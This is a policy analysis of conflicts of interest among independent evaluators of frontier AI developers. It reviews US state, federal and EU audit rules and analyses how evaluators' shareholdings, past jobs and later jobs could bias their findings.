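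Licensing evaluators would not be enough if developers could still pick among them. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, points to the agencies that rated bundles of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. The US government had certified the agencies, but the banks that sold the loans paid for the ratings and could go to a more lenient agency if they didn't like a rating. An analyst who owned no bank shares could still have worked for a firm that lost business whenever it was strict.

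The Institute for Law and AI makes the same comparison in AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, but would solve the problem with mandatory liability insurance. An evaluator that wrongly calls a model safe may lose some reputation, but an insurer that does so has to pay claims. The insurer should therefore want an accurate assessment even if the developer would prefer a favourable one. A developer could still look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would be charging too little for the risk and should eventually lose money.

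One weakness here is that the insurer's losses may come late. Scholl argues that the rating agencies kept giving generous ratings partly because the penalties were about a decade away, and an insurer's managers might also collect premiums for years before a large claim arrived. The insurer's potential loss is also limited. If a policy pays at most $1 billion and an accident does $20 billion of damage, the insurer has no financial reason to worry about the other $19 billion.

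Insurers also know little about AI so far. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether those customers have the safeguards they claim. It adds that the cyberattack insurance market took roughly 20 years to mature. To judge a developer's safeguards, an insurer would have to hire people who understand them, and many of those people would come from the same small group that holds developers' shares. An insurer would at least have its own reason to ask about those shares, because an employee who understated the risk could cost it money.

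### A neutral appointer can still send a shareholder

Defenders of personal rules reply that evaluators' own conflicts of interest add to the problem of who picks and pays them. The safety researcher who left a developer with $300,000 of vested shares would have the same interest in their price whether she was picked by the developer, a public body or a lottery. Koivula and Tlaie make this point even though they propose their own fund, which would collect money from developers and then select and pay the evaluators itself. They list shares and later jobs as separate threats to independence, and write that "funding alone is not enough" without rules for the whole profession.

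The US government's own staff are probably the best precedent for this reply. Taxpayers pay the officials who test models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the developer doesn't choose them. Section 208, which restricts officials' work on matters that affect their own finances, would be unnecessary if public pay and appointment were enough to prevent conflicts of interest.

The two problems can also make each other worse. Suppose an evaluator depends on a developer, and a manager there notices that an employee with shares in the developer has softened a paragraph. The manager has little reason to restore the original wording, since the softer version helps the organisation too. A manager at an evaluator with guaranteed access and funding could object without putting either at risk.

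Evaluators' dependence on developers affects who should apply the personal rules, but it isn't a reason to drop them. OpenAI already approves the members of some evaluation teams. It has legitimate security reasons to check who gets access to its systems, but a ban on former employees would also give it a respectable excuse to reject a critic who knows where its monitoring is weak. If an outside body kept the declarations of interests and decided on recusals and waivers, the developer could object to an evaluator but not remove her.

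Strict rules on evaluators' personal ties could make dependence on developers worse if there were no limits on their organisations' ties. A consulting firm the size of Accenture can probably find a team with no shares in Anthropic and no past jobs there, while a nonprofit that hires former safety researchers might struggle. A developer could then point to its compliance with the strictest rule on shares while choosing an evaluator that sells the developer's products. Accenture could replace a team member who owned shares, but the replacement would still work for Anthropic's business partner. It would therefore make sense to check an organisation's business with the developer before looking at what its employees own.

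## What AI laws require of evaluators

In 2026, American legislators began to write rules for the people who evaluate frontier AI. Most of the new texts limit an evaluation organisation's ties to the developer, but contain much less about what its employees own or where they used to work. Few of the rules are in force yet. The first American requirement to hire an outside evaluator, usually called an auditor in the laws, begins in 2028.

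### Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, requires a developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

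In May, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) set out the audit rules. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, so OpenAI couldn't hire Goodfire for this audit if it bought even a small stake in Goodfire. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the signed law has detailed requirements for auditors' competence and for screening them for conflicts of interest.

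The amendment defines neither "independent" nor "financial interest", so it is unclear whether shares held by an auditor's employees count. If METR is the auditor, Anthropic shares owned by a METR employee may not be a financial interest of METR's. The reporting rules suggest that they aren't, because the audit report must describe "any conflicts of interest of any personnel involved in the audit". There would be less need to report such conflicts if they already disqualified the auditor. On this reading, the safety researcher who left a developer with $300,000 of vested shares could audit her old employer, and even sign the report as lead auditor, as long as the report mentioned the shares.

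The law could be read more strictly, because it requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase American accountants use for standards that require independence from the client. But those standards concern financial accounts, and frontier AI has no settled equivalent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so that office will have to choose a reading, which a court could reject.

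The amendment's audit section sets no waiting period before people who used to work at a developer can audit it, or before evaluators can take jobs there. It requires the auditor to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, many of whom learned their skills at a developer.

The rules on disclosure are stronger, and they require much more than AEF-1's checklist does. The report must name the people who worked on the audit and explain how the auditor manages conflicts, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer must then publish it within 30 days. The developer may redact trade secrets and some information about security or public safety, but none of these exceptions clearly covers an evaluator's shares.

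A first violation of the law can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million. Because the law prohibits hiring an evaluator who has a financial interest, the developer would presumably pay the penalty, even if the evaluator had concealed the interest.

### California

California enacted two laws on AI evaluators on 9 September 2026. Neither obliges a developer to hire one.

The first, AB 1405, creates a public register. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. SecureBio's tests of what a model can do in biology probably wouldn't count. An embedded assessment might count if it checked whether a developer was following the safety framework that California requires it to publish.

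For the audits it covers, AB 1405 has the most specific rules on people in any of the American texts:

- An auditor may not do an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit is allowed.
- It may not evaluate its own work, such as a safeguard it designed for the developer.
- It may not assign anyone who worked for the developer in the previous 12 months in a job with a material role in the subject of the audit.
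- Nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the developer while taking part.

The last rule would have applied to the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic during the November 2026 assessment, if the rule had been in force and the assessment had been a covered audit. The evaluator would have had to drop out of the assessment or end the talks.

If the researcher, who left on 31 March 2026, had worked on her developer's monitoring system, the 12-month rule would keep her from auditing it until the end of March 2027. The rule wouldn't apply to her if she had studied something unrelated. This is a sensible way to deal with self-review, except that the restriction ends after a year even for an engineer who wrote the code. The separate ban on auditing one's own work has no time limit, but it applies to the "auditor", which will usually be the registered organisation rather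 than its individual employees.

Her shares raise the same difficulty. The rules on recent jobs and job talks refer to an individual, while the rule on financial interests refers to the auditor. An official might well decide that $300,000 of shares held by one member of a small team impairs the organisation's independence but $3,000 doesn't. The Government Operations Agency, the state body that will run the register, may adopt further standards on independence and could settle the question by setting a limit.

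Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules are exempt from all of these. A former safety researcher now working at an accounting firm could therefore be banned from owning any shares in the developer but face no fixed 12-month wait. If she worked at a nonprofit instead, she would face the wait, and the rule on shares would be uncertain.

AB 1405 became more lenient on later jobs as it went through the legislature. Earlier versions would have barred auditors from accepting work with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, an auditor can start discussing a job with the company the day after the audit ends. Legislators also narrowed the rule on past jobs. In some drafts, it covered anyone the company had employed in the previous year, whatever their role.

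Readers won't learn much about conflicts of interest from the register. Auditors must file their qualifications and methods, but not their employees' shares or past jobs. The audit report goes to the developer and doesn't have to list such ties either. The public can report misconduct, and the law protects an auditor's employees who do so. The penalty is removal from the register and referral to the attorney general, after the auditor has had a chance to correct the problem.

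The second law concerns "independent verification organizations", or verifiers, which are auditors the state has designated as experts in assessing AI risks. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for designation by January 2028. The agency must consider whether a verifier identifies and manages conflicts of interest, and whether it is free of "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. The law sets no limit on shares in AI developers and no waiting period for past or later jobs there. Each verifier must report yearly on changes in its funding or governance that affect its independence, and it can lose its designation over a conflict of interest that impairs its independence.

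In California, an official will decide much of what "independent" means. The agency must first consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Many of those engineers presumably own shares in their employers, and some may hope to become evaluators. Their knowledge of the work is a good reason to consult them, but the agency would do well to publish their interests too.

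### New York and Washington

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has no conflict-of-interest test for auditors because it doesn't require an audit. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, California's existing frontier law doesn't require an audit either. Developers in either state can still invite outside evaluators and agree with them on any terms about shares and former jobs.

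The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a more ambitious proposal in the U.S. House of Representatives, has sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to committee on 23 July, and it was still there in September. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill would require every large developer to have a yearly compliance audit, which would check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The rules on money and disclosure for these audits closely follow those of Illinois. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier, who would judge whether the framework itself was good enough and report at least every six months.

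The bill leaves the verifiers' independence mostly to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write the rules. The rules must cover conflicts of interest and funding, and must require verifiers to audit their own staff and leaders. To get a licence, a verifier would have to show "its independence from the artificial intelligence industry". This requirement is broader than independence from one client, and could cover shares in a rival developer, which US audit rules do not. It might also exclude an organisation staffed largely by former AI company employees. METR and Accenture could both be accepted or both be rejected, depending on how strict the under secretary is.

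The bill would also require subcontractors to meet the same conflict rules as the verifier that hired them. If the federal rules banned shareholdings, they would rule out some of the narrow subcontracting that Brundage and colleagues propose.

Each verifier's report would include a signed statement that the verifier has no conflicts of interest, as the regulations define them. The published version could omit personal information if releasing it would be a "clearly unwarranted invasion of privacy", and an evaluator could argue that this exception covers her savings. Readers might therefore learn less about individuals than in Illinois. Federal officials could see the full report on request.

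A developer that failed to hire a verifier, or refused it access, could owe up to $1 million for each day of the violation. A verifier would lose its licence if a change compromised its independence. It could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. But it would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. The insurance proposal, by contrast, relies on evaluators losing money when they are wrong.

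The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in this area, including third-party audits. That would probably end the Illinois audit. California's rules apply to auditors rather than developers, so they might survive, though auditors would have fewer state requirements to check.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" but has no rules on whether evaluators can own shares in the company, have worked there before or take a job there later, so each company can decide who is independent.

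### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, describes how. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Appendix 3.5 of that chapter commits signatories to using independent external evaluators, in addition to their own tests, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. The evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and good information security. The chapter treats them as independent if they don't depend on the developer for finance, operations or management, and if the developer doesn't control their conclusions. It sets no limit on evaluators' personal shares in the developer or former jobs there. An evaluator with a salary elsewhere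 and $300,000 of the developer's shares has an interest in its success, but may not be financially dependent on it.

A developer that can't find a qualified independent evaluator may go ahead without one. It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. It must also justify the lack of an independent evaluator in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The office can question the search, but the Code doesn't let it assign an evaluator. A stricter definition of independence could therefore leave only the developer's own tests, if every available expert in some risk owned shares in the developer.

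Breaking the Code is not itself an offence, but a signatory that ignored Appendix 3.5 would lose a convenient way to show that it complies with the AI Act. Breaching the Act can cost a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover in fines.

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission may also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. They must meet the same criteria as the scientific panel set up under Article 68, whose members the Commission selects. Panel members must be independent of "any provider" of AI systems or general-purpose models, not just the one under examination. They must publicly declare their interests, and the AI Office has to prevent and manage conflicts. Article 68 doesn't say how long ago an expert must have left a developer, or whether she may join one later, so the Commission and its AI Office have to decide what independence requires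 in such cases.

The EU's Digital Services Act sets more exact time limits for auditors of very large online platforms and search engines. Under Article 37, an audit organisation must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. The audit report includes a declaration of interests. The Commission can fine a platform that breaks the Act up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

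These limits apply to the organisation, so an auditor can employ someone who left the platform last month without breaking either 12-month rule. The article's general ban on conflicts of interest might still apply. Under a similar rule for AI, an evaluator that had sold a developer advice on its safety policy would have to wait a year before auditing that policy. METR gives such advice for free, so the drafters would have to say whether unpaid help counts as a service.

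### Where the laws stand among the three views

Several of these texts combine exclusion, disclosure and limits on the evaluation organisation's own ties, so the last column of the table gives only the view closest to each text.

| Text | Shares held by staff | Past jobs | Later jobs | Public disclosure of staff conflicts | Closest view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Unclear; ban covers the auditor | No fixed rule | No fixed rule | Yes, in the audit report | Disclosure |
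| California AB 1405 | Unclear; ban covers the auditor | 12 months, for relevant roles | No job talks during the audit | No | Exclusion |
| California SB 813 | State agency decides | State agency decides | State agency decides | State agency decides | Managing conflicts |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), licensed verifiers | Under secretary decides | Under secretary decides | Under secretary decides | Partly; private details may stay secret | Who picks and pays |
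| EU Code, Appendix 3.5 | No fixed rule | No fixed rule | No fixed rule | No | Who picks and pays |
| AI Act scientific panel | Must be independent of every provider | Same test, no fixed period | No fixed rule | Yes | Exclusion |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | General ban on conflicts | No fixed period | No fixed rule | Declaration of interests | Who picks and pays |

The table omits the RAISE Act and the White House accord because neither sets a rule for evaluators' personal ties. Among American laws, AB 1405 comes closest to excluding evaluators who have such ties, but it excludes people more clearly for a recent job or job talks than for shares. The US conflict rules for officials, by contrast, are strictest about money.

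None of the texts fully adopts the view that the developer shouldn't pick or pay its evaluator. Of the American texts, the FRONTIER Act comes closest, because a licensed verifier would have a legal right to access and would send its reports to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would still choose the verifier from the licensed list and could presumably replace it. Someone other than the developer chooses the evaluator only when the European Commission appoints its own experts, who also face one of the broadest tests of personal independence.

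## Whether shares bias an evaluator, and whether they can be given up

Most of these laws leave open whether an evaluator may own shares in the developer she evaluates. This matters more than it did a year ago, because the shares are now worth far more and Anthropic has gone public.

### What the shares are worth

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the company sold shares at $83 each. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the sale and a private placement raised more than $107 billion in total and valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. By 30 November the share price had reached $106.45. OpenAI was still private, but The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reported that it might list as early as 2027 and was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

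Much of this wealth belongs to current and former employees of the developers. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) predicted that the listing would make thousands of people millionaires on paper. A former employee's wealth depends heavily on when she received her shares. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* reports that the share price, adjusted for a later split, rose from $5.61 in March 2025 to $25.91 in February 2026 and $58.90 in May.

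If the safety researcher who left a developer on 31 March 2026 had worked at Anthropic, and her $300,000 of vested shares were valued at the February price, she would have owned about 11,600 shares. By the end of November, her financial interest would have quadrupled to about $1.2 million without her doing anything.

OpenAI's staff have been able to sell shares roughly once a year. Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO* reported that the company bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees in August 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. It had arranged a $6.6 billion tender offer in October 2025 and a $1.5 billion one in 2024. Nobody publishes what a typical former safety researcher still holds, but a few million dollars seems plausible for someone who joined either company early.

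### What a damaging finding could cost her

A rough estimate of the incentive multiplies the value of a person's shares by the fraction the price would fall if an adverse finding appeared, and then by the chance that her judgement decides whether it appears. For someone with $3 million of shares, a fall of 2% and a chance of 25%, the expected loss is:

$3,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.25 = $15,000

These inputs are guesses, so the result is uncertain too, but the calculation helps to compare cases. The researcher with $1.2 million of shares would expect to lose $6,000. A lead evaluator with $3 million of shares and a 50% chance of deciding the matter would expect to lose $30,000, while a specialist with the same holding and a 5% chance would expect to lose $3,000. This supports stricter rules for lead evaluators, unless the specialist is the only person on the team who could find the flaw.

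The 2% is the least certain number, because most findings probably wouldn't affect the share price at all, but a few could lower it drastically. Fortune China (2026), relying on Axios, reported that Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. If an evaluator held $3 million of shares and her finding had a 25% chance of making them worthless, her expected loss would be $750,000, so she has the most incentive to overlook the most important findings.

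Bad safety news may not lower the share price. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported that on 30 November Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose on the news. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) gives the day's rise as 15.9%, but lists other possible causes, including speculation about strong November revenue and the shares' addition to the global MSCI indices. Investors might also react differently to an outsider's finding that Anthropic's safeguards don't work than to a delay the company chose.

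The shares reached $115 on their first day of trading, according to The Paypers, and *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* gives a low of $73.85 six days later. With swings this large, an evaluator could hardly tell afterwards whether her report had lowered the value of her shares by 2%, though she might still worry beforehand that it would.

The formula leaves out several other things. A loss of $15,000 hurts more if the shares are nearly all she owns. A soft report could also hurt her, because other people may later find the flaw and ask why she missed it. And an embedded evaluator usually makes dozens of small decisions, about which logs to request and whose explanation to accept, rather than one big one. Each probably has a negligible effect on the share price, but if she gives the developer the benefit of the doubt every time, the effect on the report could be large.

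More fundamentally, the formula assumes that an evaluator works out how much money a finding would cost her. But owning shares may make the developer's explanations slightly more convincing to her even if she never thinks about the shares, and the formula can't estimate that effect.

### Rivals, several developers and index funds

Shares in a rival usually reverse the incentive, giving the evaluator a reason to be harsh. If an evaluator of Anthropic holds $3 million of OpenAI shares, and a damaging report on Anthropic would raise their value by 1%, her expected gain is $7,500 at the same 25% chance.

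Someone who has worked at two developers may own shares in both. Suppose she has $2 million in the developer under evaluation and $1 million in its rival. If her finding would lower the first share price by 2% and raise the second by 1%, she would lose $40,000 and gain $10,000, a net loss of $30,000. To cancel the incentive, she would need twice as much in the rival as in the developer under evaluation.

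Her gains and losses cancel only when a finding moves customers from one developer to the other. If she finds that a method used throughout the industry doesn't keep models under control, regulators might restrict every developer, and both share prices could fall. If one falls 2% and the other 1%, her expected loss grows to $12,500. A mixed portfolio may make her fairer between developers but more reluctant to report a danger they share.

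Shares in the large technology companies are harder to classify. Google's parent Alphabet competes with Anthropic through Google DeepMind, but Khaleej Times lists Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the buyers in Anthropic's private placement. An Alphabet shareholder who evaluates Claude therefore has a financial interest in both Anthropic and a competitor, and would struggle to tell which is larger.

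Index funds will soon give almost every saver a stake in Anthropic. One firm that analyses such funds estimated that they would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of 2026. But each individual's stake is tiny. An evaluator with $500,000 in a fund that has 0.2% of its money in Anthropic has a stake of $1,000, and would lose $20 if Anthropic's share price fell by 2%. Her exposure to the whole industry is larger. If 30% of the same fund is in companies that depend on the AI boom, and a finding lowers all their prices by 1%, she loses $1,500. Disqualifying her for that would make little sense, since the same rule would exclude almost everyone with a pension. This argument doesn't apply to funds that invest only in AI companies.

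The listing also means that the US exemption for officials' small holdings in listed companies now covers Anthropic shares. An official with $10,000 of these shares can now help test Claude without the waiver she would have needed before 19 November.

### Shares promised to charity

Many Anthropic employees have promised part of their shares to charity. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports that the company adds three shares for each one donated by longer-serving staff and one for each donated by newer staff. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the company's contribution could reach about $53 billion.

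A pledge removes most of the personal gain, but the donor may care a lot about what the money does. Suppose an evaluator has pledged $1 million of shares and a three-for-one match still applies after she leaves, so she can direct $4 million to charity. A 2% fall in the share price would cost her chosen charities $80,000. If she has a 25% chance of causing that fall, the expected loss is $20,000, which is more than in the original example. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to organisations associated with effective altruism, so the donor might also know the people who would lose funding.

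Several Anthropic employees have defended their shareholdings in public online discussions. One said his shares had little effect on his decisions and that he could do enough good with the money to justify keeping them. He said that when he argued inside the company for something that would cost it revenue, he didn't notice himself thinking about his shares. He had pledged half of them to charity without much hesitation, which he took as a sign that personal wealth wasn't motivating him.

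He accepted that money pledged to charity can bias people too. But he said his colleagues had promised so much to causes he supported that he would want Anthropic to succeed commercially even if he owned no shares. If he is right, one person giving up their shares does little to reduce the bias. The argument would also apply to an outside evaluator who has never owned shares but hopes that donors at Anthropic will fund her field. METR refuses donations from developers' employees, which deals with part of this problem, though other organisations its staff care about may accept them.

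The same employee thought that friends, colleagues and a secure, respected job distorted his judgement much more than his shares did. One critic answered that people don't notice everything that influences them, so the fact that he hadn't noticed an effect was poor evidence that there wasn't one. Another pointed out that dangers from AI are hard to measure, so even honest people can easily persuade themselves of the conclusion that profits them. The employee conceded that outsiders had no particular reason to believe him.

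A researcher about to join Anthropic was more troubled. He thought the conflict of interest was real and that refusing the shares would remove much of it. He planned to accept them anyway, partly to give money away and partly for his own security, his family and the freedom to choose later work. He meant to manage his finances so that he could afford for the shares to lose their value, and to reconsider if his role became more influential. He also noted that someone paid only in cash may stay quiet to protect their salary.

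Some people in these discussions thought shares could even make a warning more credible, since the person giving it stands to lose money. One employee thought this worked only inside the company, where a colleague can say that everyone would lose together. Outsiders find it hard to tell what is in the company's interest, so it is better to own nothing when warning them. This reasoning supports employees keeping their shares more than evaluators keeping theirs, because an evaluator's main audience is outside the company.

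### Votes on new drugs

American drug regulation provides better evidence than introspection does. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs, such as whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Many of these experts have ties to the company seeking approval, known as the sponsor, or to its competitors.

*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Genevieve Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at meetings from 1997 to 2011. Members with a financial interest only in the sponsor were more likely to vote in its favour than members with no ties (odds ratio 1.49). At that ratio, if a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting for the sponsor, a member with an interest only in the sponsor would have about a 60% chance. Members with interests in both the sponsor and its competitors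 were no more likely to favour the sponsor than members with no ties.

The effect was largest among people who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor and for none of its competitors. Their odds ratio was 4.97, which would turn a 50% chance into about 83%. This estimate is imprecise, as is the one for people with any exclusive tie. The reported significance levels imply plausible ranges of roughly 1.6 to 15 for the advisory board members and 1.04 to 2.1 for people with any exclusive tie, so the effect of any exclusive tie could be close to nothing.

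The study also can't prove that the ties changed anyone's vote. A company may invite a doctor onto its advisory board because she already likes its drugs. The members with several ties may have voted more evenly because their interests cancelled out, or because companies all want the most respected experts, who might be harder to sway. If interests cancel out, shares in two AI developers bias an evaluator less than shares in one. If those members were already harder to sway, telling an evaluator to buy shares in a rival developer would only add a second conflict.

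An earlier study suggests that such biases may seldom decide the outcome. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie et al., 2006) reviewed 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004 and found only a weak relationship between some kinds of conflict and votes. Excluding the members with conflicts would have made many margins less favourable to the drug under review, but would not have reversed the majority at any meeting. An AI evaluation offers less protection against one person's bias. A drug committee may have a dozen voters, whereas METR's red-teaming exercise at Anthropic had one evaluator.

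The FDA had also screened the people in these studies. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* notes that the agency regularly issued waivers for disclosed conflicts after weighing factors such as the dollar value of the interest. People with the largest stakes probably never voted, so the studies provide little evidence about someone whose shares are worth $3 million. Pham-Kanter's first result also combines shares with consulting and other payments, so it doesn't isolate the effect of ownership.

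Federal judges provide more direct but cruder evidence on shares. A Wall Street Journal investigation in 2021 found that 131 judges had heard cases involving companies in which they or their families owned stock, which US law forbids. About two-thirds of their rulings on contested motions favoured their family's financial interest. Nobody knows what proportion would have done so if the judges had owned no stock. Large companies might win most contested motions anyway, because they can afford good lawyers.

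The drug committees seem the closer comparison to AI evaluators. Their members are scarce experts who often learned their subject alongside the industry, and they weigh ambiguous evidence about a product that its maker wants to sell. But a committee member votes in public on a question the FDA has written, after reading the same briefing papers as everyone else, whereas an embedded evaluator helps decide what to look for and what to leave out. So a bias could affect the evaluator's work at more points, and outsiders would have fewer chances to see it.

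No published study appears to compare the findings of AI evaluators who own shares in a developer with the findings of those who don't. There are too few evaluations for a reliable comparison. Reliably detecting a difference between 50% and 60% would take nearly 400 independent judgements in each group, and METR lists only 22 assessments in total. Even a difference between 50% and 83% would take about 30 per group. Researchers could instead run an experiment, giving the same logs to former employees with and without shares and comparing how serious they think the problems are. But that still wouldn't separate the effect of the shares from the effects of other differences between people who kept them and people who sold.

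In medicine, some ties have also taken a long time to notice. FDA committees include patient and consumer representatives as well as scientists. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) says that the agency has paid less attention to representatives who are active in groups that drug companies fund. These representatives may own no shares and receive no payment themselves.

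### Selling the shares

Limited evidence suggests that shares bias evaluators. That might not matter much if evaluators could easily remove the doubt by selling, but sometimes they cannot sell for a while, and selling afterwards can be expensive.

Shares in a private company are the hardest to sell. Koivula and Tlaie noted in 2025 that people who come to evaluation from AI companies usually have to wait before they can cash out. When a developer does arrange a sale, it limits how much each person may sell. According to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, Anthropic's buyback of May 2025 was open to current and former employees with at least two years at the company, and each could sell up to 20% of their shares, for no more than $2 million.

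People also decline to sell. Anthropic held another tender offer early in 2026. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report that cites The Information, says employees sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion of shares that investors had reportedly been ready to buy, perhaps because some expected a better price after the listing. So far, waiting has been the better choice. Someone who sold $2 million of shares at the March 2025 price gave up stock worth about $38 million at the end of November 2026. An evaluator who says she couldn't sell may be telling the truth, but her employer should ask whether she has turned down a chance to sell.

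When a company lists its shares, it usually imposes a lock-up, an agreement that stops insiders from selling for a fixed period so that they don't flood the market. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes a schedule that covers both current and former employees and releases shares in stages through 2027. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reported that insiders could sell 10% of their locked-up shares on the first day, and that the next release would come on 15 December. With 11,600 shares, the researcher could have sold 1,160 on 19 November for about $113,000 at the closing price. At the end of the month, she would still have owned about $1.1 million of stock.

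According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, current employees may sell another 35% after the company's first quarterly results, but after that most must use preset trading plans. In these plans, they set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must then wait 60 days before the sale. This rule might no longer apply to someone who moves from Anthropic to an evaluator, but the lock-up still would.

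Embedded access can make it harder for an evaluator to give up her shares. US law forbids people to trade a listed company's shares while they know important facts that aren't public. An evaluator with a desk at Anthropic may well learn such facts in her first week, and she may then be unable to sell lawfully until they become public. If she wants to sell, she should either do so or set up a trading plan before she gets access. Evaluators who own no shares also have a legal reason to avoid trading them at all, since they may know about a bad report weeks before investors do.

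### Tax

Suppose an early employee paid almost nothing for shares now worth $3 million. If she sells them all, she could owe about $714,000 in federal capital gains tax at the top rates, plus state tax. People who paid income tax when they received their shares owe capital gains tax only on the increase in value since then, which may still be large.

US officials who must sell to avoid a conflict can postpone this tax with a certificate of divestiture if they apply before the sale and reinvest the proceeds within 60 days. They pay the tax when they sell the new investment. At 5% interest, postponing a $714,000 bill for ten years is worth about $275,000.

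The relief, in section 1043 of the tax code, covers executive branch employees, federal judges, and their spouses and dependent children. It doesn't cover part-time government advisers, or private evaluators even if their employer requires them to sell. A researcher who joins the government's evaluation institute can therefore sell shares on much better tax terms than one who joins METR to do nearly the same work. Congress could extend the relief to evaluators licensed by a public body, but it would first need to decide who qualifies, and it might hesitate to give a tax break to people who have just become millionaires.

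Tax is a weaker reason for an evaluator to keep her shares than it seems, because she would owe most of it whenever she sold. If she has to sell now, she mainly loses the chance to defer the tax and to gain from any further rise in the price. A financial adviser might recommend diversifying anyway, to reduce her risk of losing nearly everything if the AI boom ended.

### Blind trusts, gifts and giving the shares up

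In a blind trust, a trustee manages a person's investments without telling her what he buys and sells. This works when the trustee can replace the original investments. But if she puts 11,600 Anthropic shares into a trust, she knows it holds them until the trustee sells them, and the lock-up would normally bind him too. US government rules therefore still count an official's original investments as a conflict until the trustee tells her that he has disposed of them or that they are worth less than $1,000.

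An evaluator who gives her shares to charity no longer owns them, and in the United States she usually avoids capital gains tax and gets a deduction. Giving them to a donor-advised fund, an account from which she recommends grants, removes more of the conflict than a pledge to donate, though the fund's balance still depends on the share price until the fund sells. While the shares are private, a transfer may need the company's consent, which OpenAI refused to give Beth Barnes. A donor also gives up the money she would have kept after tax from a sale.

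She could also surrender the shares to the developer for nothing. That would remove the conflict at once, if the company agreed, but few people would give up several years' pay to join a nonprofit. A special buyback at a fair price would spare her that loss, but the developer would be paying her a large sum just before she evaluated it, on terms it didn't offer others. A tender offer open to all former staff avoids this problem.

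An evaluator could also offset her shares by buying options that gain value when the share price falls, though lock-ups commonly prohibit this. If she bought too many options, she would profit from a damaging report.

The British government faced several of these difficulties in June 2023, when it chose Ian Hogarth to chair its Foundation Model Taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Security Institute. Hogarth, a technology investor, had backed dozens of AI companies, including Anthropic. The government said he had agreed to measures to manage the conflicts, including selling his personal stakes in companies building foundation models, the large general-purpose models the taskforce would study. This was reasonable for a chair, who would otherwise have had a financial interest in nearly every decision.

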